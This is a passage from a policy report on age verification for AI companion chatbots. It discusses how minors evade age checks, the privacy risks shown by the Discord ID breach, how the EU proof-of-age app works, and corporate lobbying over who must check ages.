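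Apple's check restricts both the app store and the web, unlike the American app-store laws, which don't cover the browser. Its value for chatbots depends on how Apple classifies them. A 14-year-old can still download a companion app rated below 18, and the web filter blocks the companion's website only if it classifies the site as adult.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many minors get past Apple's check. Ofcom is due to report on app stores by January 2027.

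### Routes past each kind of check

The main routes work differently depending on who makes the check.

| Route | Check by the chatbot's operator | Apple's check |
|---|---|---|
| False birth date | Enough where the operator asks for nothing more | Not enough, because an adult has to provide evidence |
| Borrowed face or document | Possible, especially without liveness detection | Possible if an adult helps |
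| Adult's account | Possible until the operator notices | Possible wherever that account is in use |
| Another device | Little help, because the operator checks there too | Helps if the other device has no check |
| Browser | Little help if the website has the same check | Depends on the web filter |
| Changed location | Can help if the operator checks only British users | A VPN alone probably doesn't help, because the rule follows the account's country |
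| Chatbot that doesn't check | Always open | Closed only if the store rates the app for adults or the filter blocks the website |

In the Apple forum thread *iOS 26.4 under 18 age restrictions on iPhone, iPad* (2026), one user reported that confirming his age with a credit card unlocked every device on the account. That is convenient for an adult, but a child who uses her father's account on an old tablet may also have his permissions.

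Children commonly switch to services without age checks. In BMG's survey, 37% of children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% had chosen one because its check was easy to pass. Some may have been thinking of services that don't need a check, and BMG's list of what they were looking for didn't include chatbots. But 38% of those who chose a service without a check wanted a chat or messaging app.

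Age inference also lets minors use a service until the operator can estimate their age. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejects it as a way to enforce a minimum age for this reason. Ofcom also compared the number of users four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. The services' figures were often lower, which suggests that some had missed a significant share of their child users. If ministers apply the same standard to sexualised chatbots, operators won't be able to rely on inference alone.

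### Parents who help

According to Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks*, one in six parents in the Internet Matters research had helped their child past an age check. In BMG's survey, 4% of children said they had learned how to do it from a parent or guardian. The surveys covered different ages, and one asked parents while the other asked children. A parent who enters a false birth date for a child may count that as helping, while the child may not think of it as being taught.

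Parents more often help with VPNs. Of the children who had used one, 22% had a parent's help setting it up, and parents paid for the VPNs of 43% of current users. Many of these parents probably wanted to protect the family's privacy. A VPN that covers the whole household can also make a child appear to be abroad, even if nobody meant to deceive.

In BMG's survey, 25% of parents knew that their child had got past an age check, and another 14% had a child who had done so without their knowledge. Among children who had got past a check, 39% said they would be less likely to do it again if their parents were notified. A notification would do little in a family where the parent had helped.

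Device checks depend on parents more than operator checks do. A parent who confirms her age on a phone and then hands it to her 15-year-old has removed Apple's restrictions from every app, including companions she has never heard of. If she helps him past one operator's check, he gets access to only that chatbot. Texas lets a parent decide that her son is ready for a companion app. Under Britain's proposed ban, her consent wouldn't let him use a sexualised chatbot, so helping him past the check would defeat the rule.

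### Whether partial evasion defeats the purpose

Evidence on age checks for pornography suggests that they deter casual visitors and younger children more than determined teenagers. In BMG's survey, 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had got past a check, compared with 43% of 13- to 17-year-olds. A check that stops most 11-year-olds is useful even if many 16-year-olds get past it.

Companion chatbots are a harder case because much of the harm people fear comes from months of conversation, and a teenager who gets past the check once can have access for all that time. A check probably does the most good before the first conversation, when she has no attachment to a character and little to lose by giving up.

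The effect of an age check also depends on where the minors who evade it go. Suppose a companion app with 1,000 minors introduces a check, after which 600 stop using companions, 100 stay under a false age and 300 move to a service that doesn't check. If the harm to each user who stays is unchanged, total harm falls only if the other service is less than three times as harmful per user. A service that has no safeguards for users in crisis and permits sexual role-play might be more harmful than that.

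Nobody has measured these shares for chatbots, and they would vary with the rule. A teenager who can keep using a milder version has less reason to leave than one the operator shuts out. The calculation also leaves out any help or comfort from the app that the 600 would lose.

Regulators can reduce the number of people who move to services without age checks by pursuing those services. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had added checks or blocked British users. It had also fined seven providers. Yet the number of sites with age checks among Britain's 100 most popular pornography sites has fallen steadily since January, because sites without checks have become more popular. The same could happen with companion services, and Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions may push children towards foreign chatbots or models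 they run themselves.

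## The Discord breach and the European proof-of-age app: privacy costs

In autumn 2025 hackers broke into customer-support records at Discord, a messaging service, and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Chatbot operators use the same kinds of age check as Discord, and sometimes the same outside firms.

According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the documents came from users' appeals about their age, which an outside support company called 5CA reviewed. By Discord's account, the attackers compromised 5CA, not Discord itself, and wanted a ransom. They could also access names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff, but not passwords or users' ordinary conversations.

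The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs of documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record that the numbers in circulation were wrong and part of the extortion attempt, though both sides had a reason to misstate the figure.

Discord stopped working with the vendor, informed law enforcement and data protection authorities, and refused to pay. But it kept using outside firms, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that a later vendor, Persona, had also come under scrutiny. Persona also checks ages for ChatGPT and Character.AI.

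### How documents pile up

The leaked documents belonged to people who had contested a decision about their age. A service that never asks most users for a passport can still collect many identity documents this way. At the rate NIST measured for Yoti's face scan with a threshold of 25, a chatbot with 900,000 adult users would send about 83,000 of them to a further check. If they all showed a document, the chatbot would collect more documents than the Discord breach exposed.

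The size of the collection also depends on how long the company keeps the documents. If 1,000 people a day submit one, a firm that deletes them after seven days holds about 7,000 at any time, while one that keeps them for two years holds 730,000. Discord didn't state in its notice how long 5CA had kept the images.

Every additional company that collects documents adds to the risk of a breach. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a breach in any year. A user who has shown her passport to ten chatbots, each of which kept a copy, then has nearly a 10% chance each year that at least one of them leaks it. If a single specialist firm checks her age for all ten, the chance falls to 1%, but that firm holds everybody's documents, which makes it a more attractive target.

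An age-check record can do harm even if it contains no identity document. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia and Georgetown, points out in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification—and Its Limitations* (2025) that if only sexual content requires an age check, a person's presence in the checker's database reveals an interest in pornography. His point would apply equally to a companion app that offers sexual role-play.

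Discord's users hadn't chosen 5CA, and Discord could say the breach wasn't its own. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that research on age checks for children rarely identifies who is accountable when a check wrongly excludes a child, or how the child can appeal.

### Who learns what

The placement of a check determines which companies learn a user's age, and which of them can connect it to a particular chatbot.

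| Check | Who learns the birth date | Who learns which chatbot she uses | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document shown to the operator's outside checker | The checker, and sometimes the operator | The checker and the operator | The document until the checker deletes it, and the result in her account |
| Age inference by the operator | Nobody, but the operator has an estimate | The operator | The estimate, and the history behind it |
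| App store, as in Texas | The store, if she proves her age with a document | The store and the operator, and for a minor the parent | Her age category at the store; developers must delete their copy after the check |
| Operating system, as in California | The operating system's provider, if someone enters it | The operator, and the provider if it records requests | The age or birth date on the device account |
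| European proof-of-age app | The issuer of the proof | Only the operator, if the system works as intended | Proofs on the phone for up to three months, and any log the issuer keeps |

An app store already knows which chatbots a person has downloaded, so a check there mainly adds her age and, for a minor, her link to a parent. An operating-system check keeps documents away from operators, and in California it requires no document, but it gives many more companies some information about her age.

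### What an age range gives away

Because every app developer in California must request the age signal, a company that wants to profile or manipulate children will learn which phones belong to children. Some proposals would therefore limit which apps receive the signal.

An app that requests the range repeatedly can also work out a birth date. If a girl's phone reports "13 to 15" on 3 March and "16 to 17" on 4 March, she has just turned 16, and the app can calculate her exact date of birth. An app she opens once a week can narrow the date to a week. The ranges change at 13, 16 and 18, so most children who have a phone throughout their teens will cross all three boundaries, while people who are already adults will cross none. An operating system could blur the date by updating everyone's range on the first of the month, but some people would then wait a few weeks after turning 18 to get the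 adult version of a chatbot.

The age range also helps companies with device fingerprinting, which means recognising a phone or computer by its combination of traits, such as model, language, time zone and screen settings. The range is meant to protect children, but as an extra trait it would make them easier to track, and it singles out minors more than adults. Suppose 80% of phones report "18 or over" and 4% report "13 to 15". A company could then rule out only 20% of phones when looking for an adult's, but 96% when looking for a 14-year-old's.

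### Age inference reads private conversations

Age inference avoids collecting passports that hackers could steal, but it requires the operator to analyse what its users do. Google's system uses the kinds of information people search for and the categories of YouTube videos they watch, according to a company statement that Bellovin quotes. A chatbot operator has more intimate evidence, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, break-ups and fights with their parents.

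The operator already processes these conversations to produce replies, so inferring age from them may collect little new data, but it does put the conversations to a new use. When a girl confides that she is afraid of starting high school, her remark becomes evidence of her age, and the resulting estimate stays with her account. The operator also gains a reason to keep old conversations, since patterns over time can improve the estimate. Colorado's draft requirement to keep estimates up to date would make the analysis continuous.

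OpenAI lists only the general topics of conversation among its signals. Using these is less intrusive than searching every sentence for signs that a user is young, but users can't check which of the two a company does.

Age inference errors also lead to document checks. Bellovin gives the example of searches about university admission, which mostly come from 17- and 18-year-olds but also from older people, such as Israelis who have finished military service. If a chatbot's age model puts a 21-year-old applicant in the teen version, he has to submit a selfie or a document to get out. An operator that runs this check itself then holds his face or legal name alongside months of private conversation. OpenAI leaves the document with Persona, so a thief would have to break into both companies to get the document and the conversations. A small companion app may store them together.

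### How the European app works

The European Union's proof-of-age app is meant to let a service confirm that a user is an adult without learning who she is. The European Commission publishes a design and sample code that member states use to build their own apps. Lueks and colleagues argue that EU law, including its data protection rules, pushes designers towards privacy-preserving methods, such as pseudonymous age tokens, and away from central databases of identity documents.

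The European Commission's *How It Works* and the European Commission's *Threat Model* describe the process. For an adult who wants to open a companion chatbot on her laptop, it goes like this:

1. She installs her country's app on her phone and proves her age to an approved issuer. She can use a national electronic identity, scan a passport or identity card and take a selfie, visit a counter at a post office, or go through an app that has already identified her, such as her bank's.
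2. The issuer sends her phone a batch of about 30 digital proofs. Each contains the statement that its holder is over 18, with the issuer's digital signature, but no name or birth date. The proofs should last no more than three months, after which she has to prove her age again.
3. The chatbot's website asks for a proof. Her phone shows her which site is asking, and she approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. Her phone and laptop confirm over Bluetooth that they are close together.
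4. Her phone answers the request. The website checks the answer against a list of approved issuers that it has already downloaded, so it doesn't contact the issuer, which never learns of the visit.

A 16-year-old has no such proof, so the website treats her like an adult who hasn't shown one. Countries can adapt the app to other ages, such as 13 and over, but a child would then need a way to prove her age to the issuer.

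### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

A digital signature is a number that only the issuer can produce and anyone can check. Each one is different, so if the phone sent the signed statement, the website could compare the signature with the issuer's records and find out whose it was. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove that it holds a properly signed statement without sending the statement or the signature.

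A small example shows how someone can prove she has something without revealing it. Anna's secret number is 7. All results here are remainders after division by 23, and Anna has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody could feasibly work out the secret from the published number.

1. Anna picks a random number, 5, and sends the website the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
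2. The website sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. Anna multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number, which gives 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she subtracts 22 and sends 4.
4. The website compares 2⁴ with 9 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 16, so it accepts.

Somebody who doesn't know the secret could prepare an opening number that works for one challenge, but only by guessing that challenge in advance. Her chance of guessing correctly is one in 11 here and negligible with large numbers. The website learns nothing about the 7 from the exchange, because it could have made up an equally convincing record by choosing a challenge and a reply and then calculating an opening number to fit.

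The European app uses a much more complex method to prove a longer claim. It turns the signature check into a long series of calculations, and the phone proves that it holds a statement and a signature for which every calculation comes out right. Each proof is tied to one visit, so nobody can copy and reuse it. Outside reviewers examined the method in 2025, and its developers fixed the problems they found.

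Some phones can't produce a zero-knowledge proof. They send the signed statement itself, which websites have to accept, and delete it after one use. Two websites that share their records can't match the same person, because each has received a different signature. But an issuer that secretly kept copies could identify the person if a website passed on the statement it had received. The European Commission rates this risk as low because it would require both wrongdoing by a supervised issuer and the website's help.

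### Rollout and flaws

According to the European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification*, the design was ready on 15 April 2026, and the Commission has recommended that member states roll out age verification by the end of the year. The Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* lists seven countries piloting it: France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland.

Denmark released its app, AltID, on 3 June. Adam Lebech, deputy director of the Danish digitalisation agency, said that the app logs nothing and keeps all information on the user's phone (Kott, *Den blev kaldt ”GokkePas” og ”Appdolf Hitler*, 2026). More than 230,000 people had downloaded it by 23 July (B.T., *230.000 har hentet ny mobilapp til digital legitimation*, 2026).

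The app is meant first for pornography, gambling and alcohol sales, but chatbots may follow. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would extend age checks to AI services and app stores (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia rejects age limits and that Germany is among the member states with doubts about requiring parents to prove custody of a child.

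Security researchers found serious flaws in the sample app within hours of its presentation in April. Paul Moore showed he could bypass its protections in under two minutes, according to heise online's *EU age verification app*. The app stored its PIN insecurely, and an attacker could reset the limit on PIN attempts and switch off the fingerprint check. The Commission replied that Moore had tested an outdated demonstration version. The researchers denied this, and the Commission later explained that the newest version online was also a demonstration. Its spokesman then announced an update, according to RTÉ's *EU updates age-check app after vulnerabilities found*.

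These flaws would mostly help someone who already has an adult's phone. A weakness in enrolment could matter more, because it would let people create false proofs. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* warned that anybody could forge an age credential without a valid passport. Yivi makes a competing app, but the European Commission also accepts that the phone's owner can manipulate the sample app's passport check, because the issuer gets no independent evidence that the check happened. Countries are supposed to replace that part before release.

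A thief who stole an issuer's signing key could also produce unlimited false proofs. By default, issuers can't cancel individual proofs, so forgeries could circulate for up to three months.

Other critics think the app protects privacy less well than the Commission promises. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that zero-knowledge proofs were optional. The Commission's August 2026 revision answers much of this objection by making these proofs the required method, though phones that can't produce them still send the signed statement. The rules also don't require issuers to keep permanent records, but EDRi wants them to forbid the practice.

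EDRi also objects that the Danish app contains proprietary code that outsiders can't inspect. Danes therefore have to take Lebech's assurance that nothing is logged largely on trust. vrypan (2026), a blogger who defends the European system, lists other ways a careless version could undo its privacy, including device fingerprinting that links supposedly anonymous proofs.

### Bellovin's objections

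Six months before the European app was ready, Bellovin argued that the cryptography is the easy part. In his design, a user proves her age once to an identity provider and receives a main credential, from which she can derive separate credentials for different websites. Nobody can link these to one another or to her. He thinks the obstacles outside the cryptography may be insurmountable, especially in some countries.

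One obstacle is issuing the credential. Britain and the United States have no national identity card, so providers would have to accept many kinds of document. A person with two passports or two driving licences could get two credentials and give one to a minor. People who want to cheat would look for the least careful provider, and websites that pay for the checks would prefer the cheapest. Estonia's mandatory digital card avoids many of these problems.

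To guard against careless issuers, the European design has websites accept proofs only from issuers on the EU's list, and a government can provide the app itself. Asked about the European app in July 2026, Bellovin replied in *Anonymous age verification* (2026) that zero-knowledge proofs make anonymous checks possible if users can supply suitable evidence, which is easier in some places than in others.

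Credential sharing is harder to prevent. In Bellovin's design, anyone who lends a credential's secret key also gives away the key to their main credential. This deters people only if they use the main credential for other things that matter to them, such as opening a bank account. But the more uses it has, the more a person loses if a government cancels it, and Bellovin worries that authoritarian governments would cancel the credentials of people they dislike.

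The Commission relies on practical limits instead. Proofs expire, each works only once, and issuers are supposed to restrict how many batches a person can obtain. The Bluetooth check also makes it hard for an adult elsewhere to help a minor remotely. These limits should prevent a large trade in proofs, but they won't stop a father from approving a request for his daughter or enrolling her phone in his name. The Commission accepts that risk because preventing it would mean matching the user's face or fingerprint to the enrolled identity at every check.

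If a chatbot asks for proof only when someone opens an account, the father has to approve just once. Bellovin also expects some adults to set up accounts and give the passwords to minors, possibly for a fee. Asking for proof every month would make this more trouble, but every adult would have to repeat the check too.

Bellovin considers the obstacle facing people without documents the most important. He imagines Chris, an older American who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child in the countryside. Chris may need a birth certificate from another state, other papers such as utility bills, and a lift to a government office at least 80 kilometres away. Chris would also have to explain the trip to the child, and then probably use the child's computer or one at a library.

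Europe's mix of enrolment routes would help someone like Chris who has an account with a participating bank, and the phone can prove age to a website open on another computer. But the app still excludes people without a suitable smartphone, as EDRi points out, and people without identity documents. Bellovin would reply that any system based on documents has this problem, whether or not it protects privacy.

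The usual remedy is to offer several methods. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) concludes that no single kind of evidence is enough and that many of the most private designs aren't widely available. It recommends letting people choose a more private method where they have one. Someone with a passport and a recent phone could then prove their age to a companion chatbot anonymously, while someone without a passport might have to scan their face or let the operator infer their age from their conversations.

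## Meta, Apple, Google and OpenAI: lobbying over who must check

A company that has to check ages must also handle personal data, turn away some customers and take legal responsibility for mistakes. Meta, Apple and Google have each urged legislators to put most of that burden on someone else. OpenAI has supported age checks by chatbot operators, including itself, but has tried to limit the other legal requirements they would face.

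| Company | What it runs | Placement it has backed | What that would mean for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and a chatbot inside them | App store | Apple and Google would check ages, ask parents for consent and face lawsuits over errors |
| Apple | The iPhone's software and its app store | Service level, with an age range from the device | Each operator would have to act on the user's age and answer for the result |
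| Google | Android, its app store, YouTube and the Gemini chatbot | Duties shared between stores and developers | Social media companies would carry more of the cost |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Service level | Rivals without an age model would have to build or buy one |

### Meta and the app stores

By late 2023 Meta was calling for a federal law that would make app stores ask parents to approve children's downloads. It hired the polling firm Morning Consult, which found that 79% of parents wanted to approve downloads, preferably in one place such as an app store, according to Fortune (2023). The poll compared two ways of asking for parents' approval, so it doesn't show whether parents would prefer a check at the store to stricter rules for the apps.

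The campaign then moved to the states. LexisNexis reports that nearly half of them had considered age limits for social media that year, and that Meta began to argue, first in Louisiana, that app stores should do the checking. Apple helped defeat an app store bill there in 2024, according to Pluribus News, but Louisiana passed one in 2025.

In 2025 Meta, X and Snap wrote to South Dakota legislators to praise a similar bill (New America, *App Stores vs. Platforms*, 2025) and sent a joint letter to Alabama legislators. Nicole Lopez, Meta's global director of youth safety policy, told an Alabama House committee, "This is what parents want." The Alabama bill failed that year. The legislature unanimously passed a new version in February 2026 (Everett, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*, 2026).

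Meta's stated reason is convenience for parents. After Utah passed the first law requiring app stores to check ages, AFP (2025) reported that the company welcomed a "one-stop-shop" for approving the many apps teenagers want. That would help a mother whose daughter uses 30 apps, because she could answer every request in one place instead of learning 30 sets of parental controls.

Store checks would also spare app makers the duty of verifying ages themselves. That duty would expose them to many expensive lawsuits and require a complex new system for sensitive data about minors, according to *Meta, app makers launch Washington lobby to fight Apple and Google* (Birnbaum, 2025). In April 2025 Meta, Spotify and Match Group, which owns dating apps, founded the Coalition for a Competitive Mobile Experience to lobby on the issue. The coalition also pursues an older complaint, that Apple and Google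 discriminate against other companies' software and devices, and it offered to help the Justice Department in its cases against them.

Meta was less open about its support for one campaign group. In July 2025 Emily Birnbaum reported for Bloomberg, citing three people familiar with the funding, that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that leads the push for app store age checks. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*, which quotes her report, adds that the alliance wrote the model legislation behind the App Store Accountability Acts. Sacha Haworth, who heads a campaign group critical of the large technology companies, complained in The Tech Oversight Project's *Pouncing upon this moment right now is critical* (2025) that companies like Meta secretly fund groups and refuse to answer questions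 about it.

An online dossier by the anonymous TBOTE Project makes much larger claims about Meta's spending. Pixel Envy recommends caution because the project doesn't appear to have editors or fact-checkers. Bloomberg's finding is narrower and better supported but doesn't include an amount.

Congress has received letters that look like the work of an organised campaign. For a hearing in December 2025, Representative John James submitted a compilation of letters supporting his federal app store bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) reproduces them. Four people sent identical letters, and other letters also share wording. Many repeat that 88% of parents support the bill. The same record contains a memorandum on a poll by the Digital Childhood Alliance. None of this shows who wrote the letters, and the signatories may well agree with them.

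Several of the letters mention chatbots. One warns of "sexualized AI chatbots" and another of teenagers "driven to suicide". But another praises the bill for treating every app alike, "from Roblox to the Bible app", so the bill has no special rule for companion AI.

A store check would burden Meta's chatbot less than its rivals'. Under a law like Texas's, the mother of a 15-year-old girl would be asked to approve Chai or ChatGPT by name, whereas approving WhatsApp or Instagram would give her daughter access to Meta's chatbot. Meta would also receive the girl's age range, and the Texas law protects developers that rely on it in good faith. However, Meta could no longer claim not to know that she is 15.

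Meta faces thousands of lawsuits from young users and their families, and it has lobbied Congress for immunity from such claims over products like Instagram, according to Reuters' *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* (2026). Reuters relied on one unnamed source and on draft legislative language it had seen.

Meta checks some ages itself. Instagram asks new users for their birth date, and Pixel Envy argues that the company could introduce stricter controls there without waiting for a law. PBS reports that Meta accepts identity documents, which it promises to delete within 30 days. The app store laws would add to these checks without forbidding them, so Meta's support for those laws doesn't explain why its own sign-up relies on a birth date the user types in.

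### Apple and Google

Apple and Google have argued that apps should be responsible for keeping minors out. Under app store laws like Texas's, the two companies would have to verify the ages of millions of users, contact parents for every download and pay penalties for violations. If the duty fell on apps, each chatbot operator would have to do that work for its own users.

Their positions differ somewhat, probably because their businesses do. Google owns YouTube and Gemini as well as an app store, so it would face duties under either arrangement. In March 2025 it asked state legislators to reject bills that would make stores share users' ages broadly with developers, and it proposed its own framework. Google said such sharing would endanger minors' privacy (Bloomberg Law, *Google Fights Meta-Backed App Store Restrictions in Statehouses*, 2025). Kareem Ghanem, who handles public policy for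 Google, told Axios (2025) that he wanted social media companies to have "skin in the game" and called some of the bills a cynical attempt to leave everything to the stores.

Google also opposed California's Digital Age Assurance Act in July 2025, when the bill still required parents' consent for downloads (Bloomberg Government, *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check*, 2025). The final act has no such requirement and requires much less of Apple and Google than the Texas law does. But it does require them to share an age range with every app, and Google had objected to broad sharing in other states.

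Apple's products have changed more than its legal position. After resisting Louisiana's bill, it built a tool that lets apps request an age range, and in Britain it now asks iPhone users to confirm that they are adults, though the law doesn't require this. The British check weakens any argument that a store can't check ages, but not the objection that a 16-year-old shouldn't need a parent's permission to download a news app.

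Much of the two companies' opposition comes through trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which is already fighting the Texas law, sued Alabama in October 2026 and called its law "a broad censorship regime". Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's attorney general is still asking the public how stores should verify ages and stop minors from getting around the checks. Everett reports that people can respond until 8 January. Until the state writes rules, stores can use commercially available methods.

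The App Association (2026), an Apple-backed group that represents small developers, argues that an Arizona app store bill would slow down small teams because they would have to ask parents for consent again for each significant change to an app. That is plausible for a two-person company that updates the model in its homework chatbot every month. The association has been less careful in its advertising. According to Pixel Envy, it ran ads in Texas, Alabama, Louisiana and Ohio that linked the store bills to pornography companies. The adult industry's main lobby said it wasn't pushing for the bills, and it would have little reason to, since app stores ban most pornography. Pixel Envy also says the industry wants checks on the device, which would mean its websites didn't have to do them.

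Funding doesn't always predict which side a group takes. Meta had celebrated Utah's law, but the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, warned that it put residents' privacy at risk. AFP reports that most of the group's money comes from Apple, Google and Meta's European arm.

### OpenAI's ballot measure

OpenAI's campaign began with AB 1064, a 2025 California bill that it helped to defeat. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, which would have kept minors away from some chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense blamed the industry's lobbying and promised to return with a stronger bill.

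That autumn it proposed a ballot measure, which would let voters pass similar rules without the governor. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure, which, according to CalMatters, largely repeated the chatbot law that Newsom had just signed, including its reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Under both measures, the one with more votes would win, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one. Critics called OpenAI's measure manipulative.

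OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The joint Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have required operators to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to minors. It would also have required independent audits and parental controls, and banned simulated romantic relationships with minors (Common Sense Media, 2026). James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said that competing measures would only confuse voters. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he hoped the act would become a model for other states.

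Common Sense gave up two important provisions. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the joint version left enforcement to the attorney general, whereas Common Sense's version would have let people sue. The joint version also dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. OpenAI was still planning to offer erotica to verified adults at the time, so that ban might have kept all minors off ChatGPT.

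The age check itself added little burden for OpenAI, which began rolling out ChatGPT's age prediction eleven days after the agreement. A smaller operator would have had to build such a system or pay for one.

Other child safety groups objected within weeks. In a letter to legislators, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California argued that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", which left out emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. John Bennett, the Initiative's director, complained that Common Sense had negotiated without its usual allies. He also pointed out that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Because chatbots change quickly, that requirement could have kept an outdated rule in place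 for years.

The sponsors put the initiative on hold and turned to the legislature. In March EPIC (2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. They objected that the initiative limited families' ability to sue, and noted that at least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. They concluded, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules".

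Meanwhile a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking child safety organisations for support. Some of the organisers told the San Francisco Standard they were blindsided to learn OpenAI was behind it, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* adds that the coalition's outreach and public materials didn't disclose that the company was its main funder.

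The funding wasn't entirely secret. OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the act, and its *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state in January, gives a committee name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The filing was public, but a volunteer who gets an email from a parents' coalition has no particular reason to look for it.

On 31 August 2026 OpenAI endorsed the bill that became Adam's Law. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, puts the duty to determine a user's age first among the requirements the company supports. She writes that teenagers should keep access to useful AI with strong default protections, and she defends ChatGPT's memory as a way to recognise worrying patterns and support longer school projects. The enacted law partly reflects her position on memory, with looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds.

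Adam's Law is harder on OpenAI than the company's own proposals. It lets harmed minors sue, which the joint measure would not have done. OpenAI may have judged that a law was coming anyway, and it had already built much of what this one required. The law also did not ban minors outright.

The partnership doesn't seem to have made Common Sense lenient toward OpenAI. Later in 2026, Common Sense's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

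### Companies that sell age checks

Firms that sell age checks gain most when every operator needs one. Persona already checks ages for ChatGPT and Character.AI. If a state required 50 companion services to check ages, suppliers could compete for 50 contracts and charge for checking the same person several times. Requiring app stores to check instead would create far fewer customers, and Apple and Google could do much of the work themselves. California's approach, in which users type in a birth date, needs no supplier.

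New York's rules require yearly certification, which would also bring work to the companies that test age-check products. One of them, the Age Check Certification Scheme, ran the Australian trial that concluded age assurance could work. The firm had an interest in that conclusion, but others could also test the products it reported on.

Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has another company, World, that offers age checks. He therefore has a separate interest in the rules, since more legal duties on operators could give World more customers. There is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's campaign, and when users appeal an age decision, ChatGPT sends them to Persona, not World.

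### What the lobbying shows about the merits

Store checks would save Meta money whether or not they protected anyone, so its support is poor evidence of whether they work. Apple's and Google's opposition is equally poor evidence. New America concluded in early 2025 that technology companies saw age laws as inevitable and were trying to pass the cost to one another. That explains why they lobby, but legislators still have to decide where the check would do the most good.

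People outside the companies also disagree. Thayer (2025), writing for a Harvard law journal, argues that Apple and Google are best placed to verify ages because nearly everything in the digital economy passes through them. Jones co-wrote a brief supporting the Texas law. Winecoff and Cooper would instead hold developers accountable for giving minors safer defaults, and oppose laws that make app stores send age information for that purpose. Their conclusion is close to what Apple and Google want, but they base it on who can act on a user's age, not on who would pay.

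Thayer's argument is weaker for chatbots than for most apps, because a teenager can reach a chatbot through a browser or inside a messaging app. These gaps favour Meta, but they would be just as large whoever had written the bill.

A company's interest deserves more weight when the public cannot check its claims. Meta paid for the poll of parents, and only OpenAI knows how often its age model fails. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but each company had a reason to publish only what helped its case. Independent tests can settle such questions, as NIST's tests did for face scans.

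Hidden funding causes a different problem. Legislators often judge a bill partly by how many groups support it, and if one company funds several of those groups, the count overstates independent support. Sponsorship alone proves little, since both Meta and Google fund children's organisations such as the Girl Scouts, according to Reuters' *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*. Legislators would need to know which groups a company pays to work on the bill.

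Critics of OpenAI's ballot measure objected that a company facing lawsuits shouldn't write the rules. They also objected to the measure's treatment of lawsuits by families and to the two-thirds vote needed to amend it. Adam's Law answered these last two objections by giving harmed minors a way to sue and letting the legislature amend it by an ordinary vote.

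## The Knight-Georgetown proposal and its critics

In July 2026, Winecoff and Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed dividing responsibility differently from both the Texas and California laws. App developers (for chatbots, the operators) would be legally responsible for protecting minors. Operating systems would only have to supply an age signal to apps that request one, and this duty would cover mobile devices but not computers. App stores would have no duty to pass on users' ages.

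The proposal is meant for laws that require safer defaults. Winecoff and Cooper expect milder limits to ease teenagers into healthier habits and make them more willing to respect age limits over time. They also think laws requiring safer defaults may hold up better in court. They say laws that bar minors may need different arrangements.

### The operator answers for the result

Winecoff and Cooper make developers responsible because the harms come from how a product works, and only its developer can change that. Apple can keep a companion app off a 14-year-old's phone, but it can't stop the chatbot from telling her it is lonely without her. Blocking the app also removes parts that she and her parents may want to keep, such as help with schoolwork.

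They compare the developer to a restaurant, which has to serve safe food even though it relies on farmers and distributors, and manages that risk through contracts, audits and insurance. A chatbot developer could likewise buy face scans from Persona, use the phone's age signal or infer ages itself, but it would have to make sure the age information met the law's standard. They don't want the law to prescribe one source, because that would discourage better methods.

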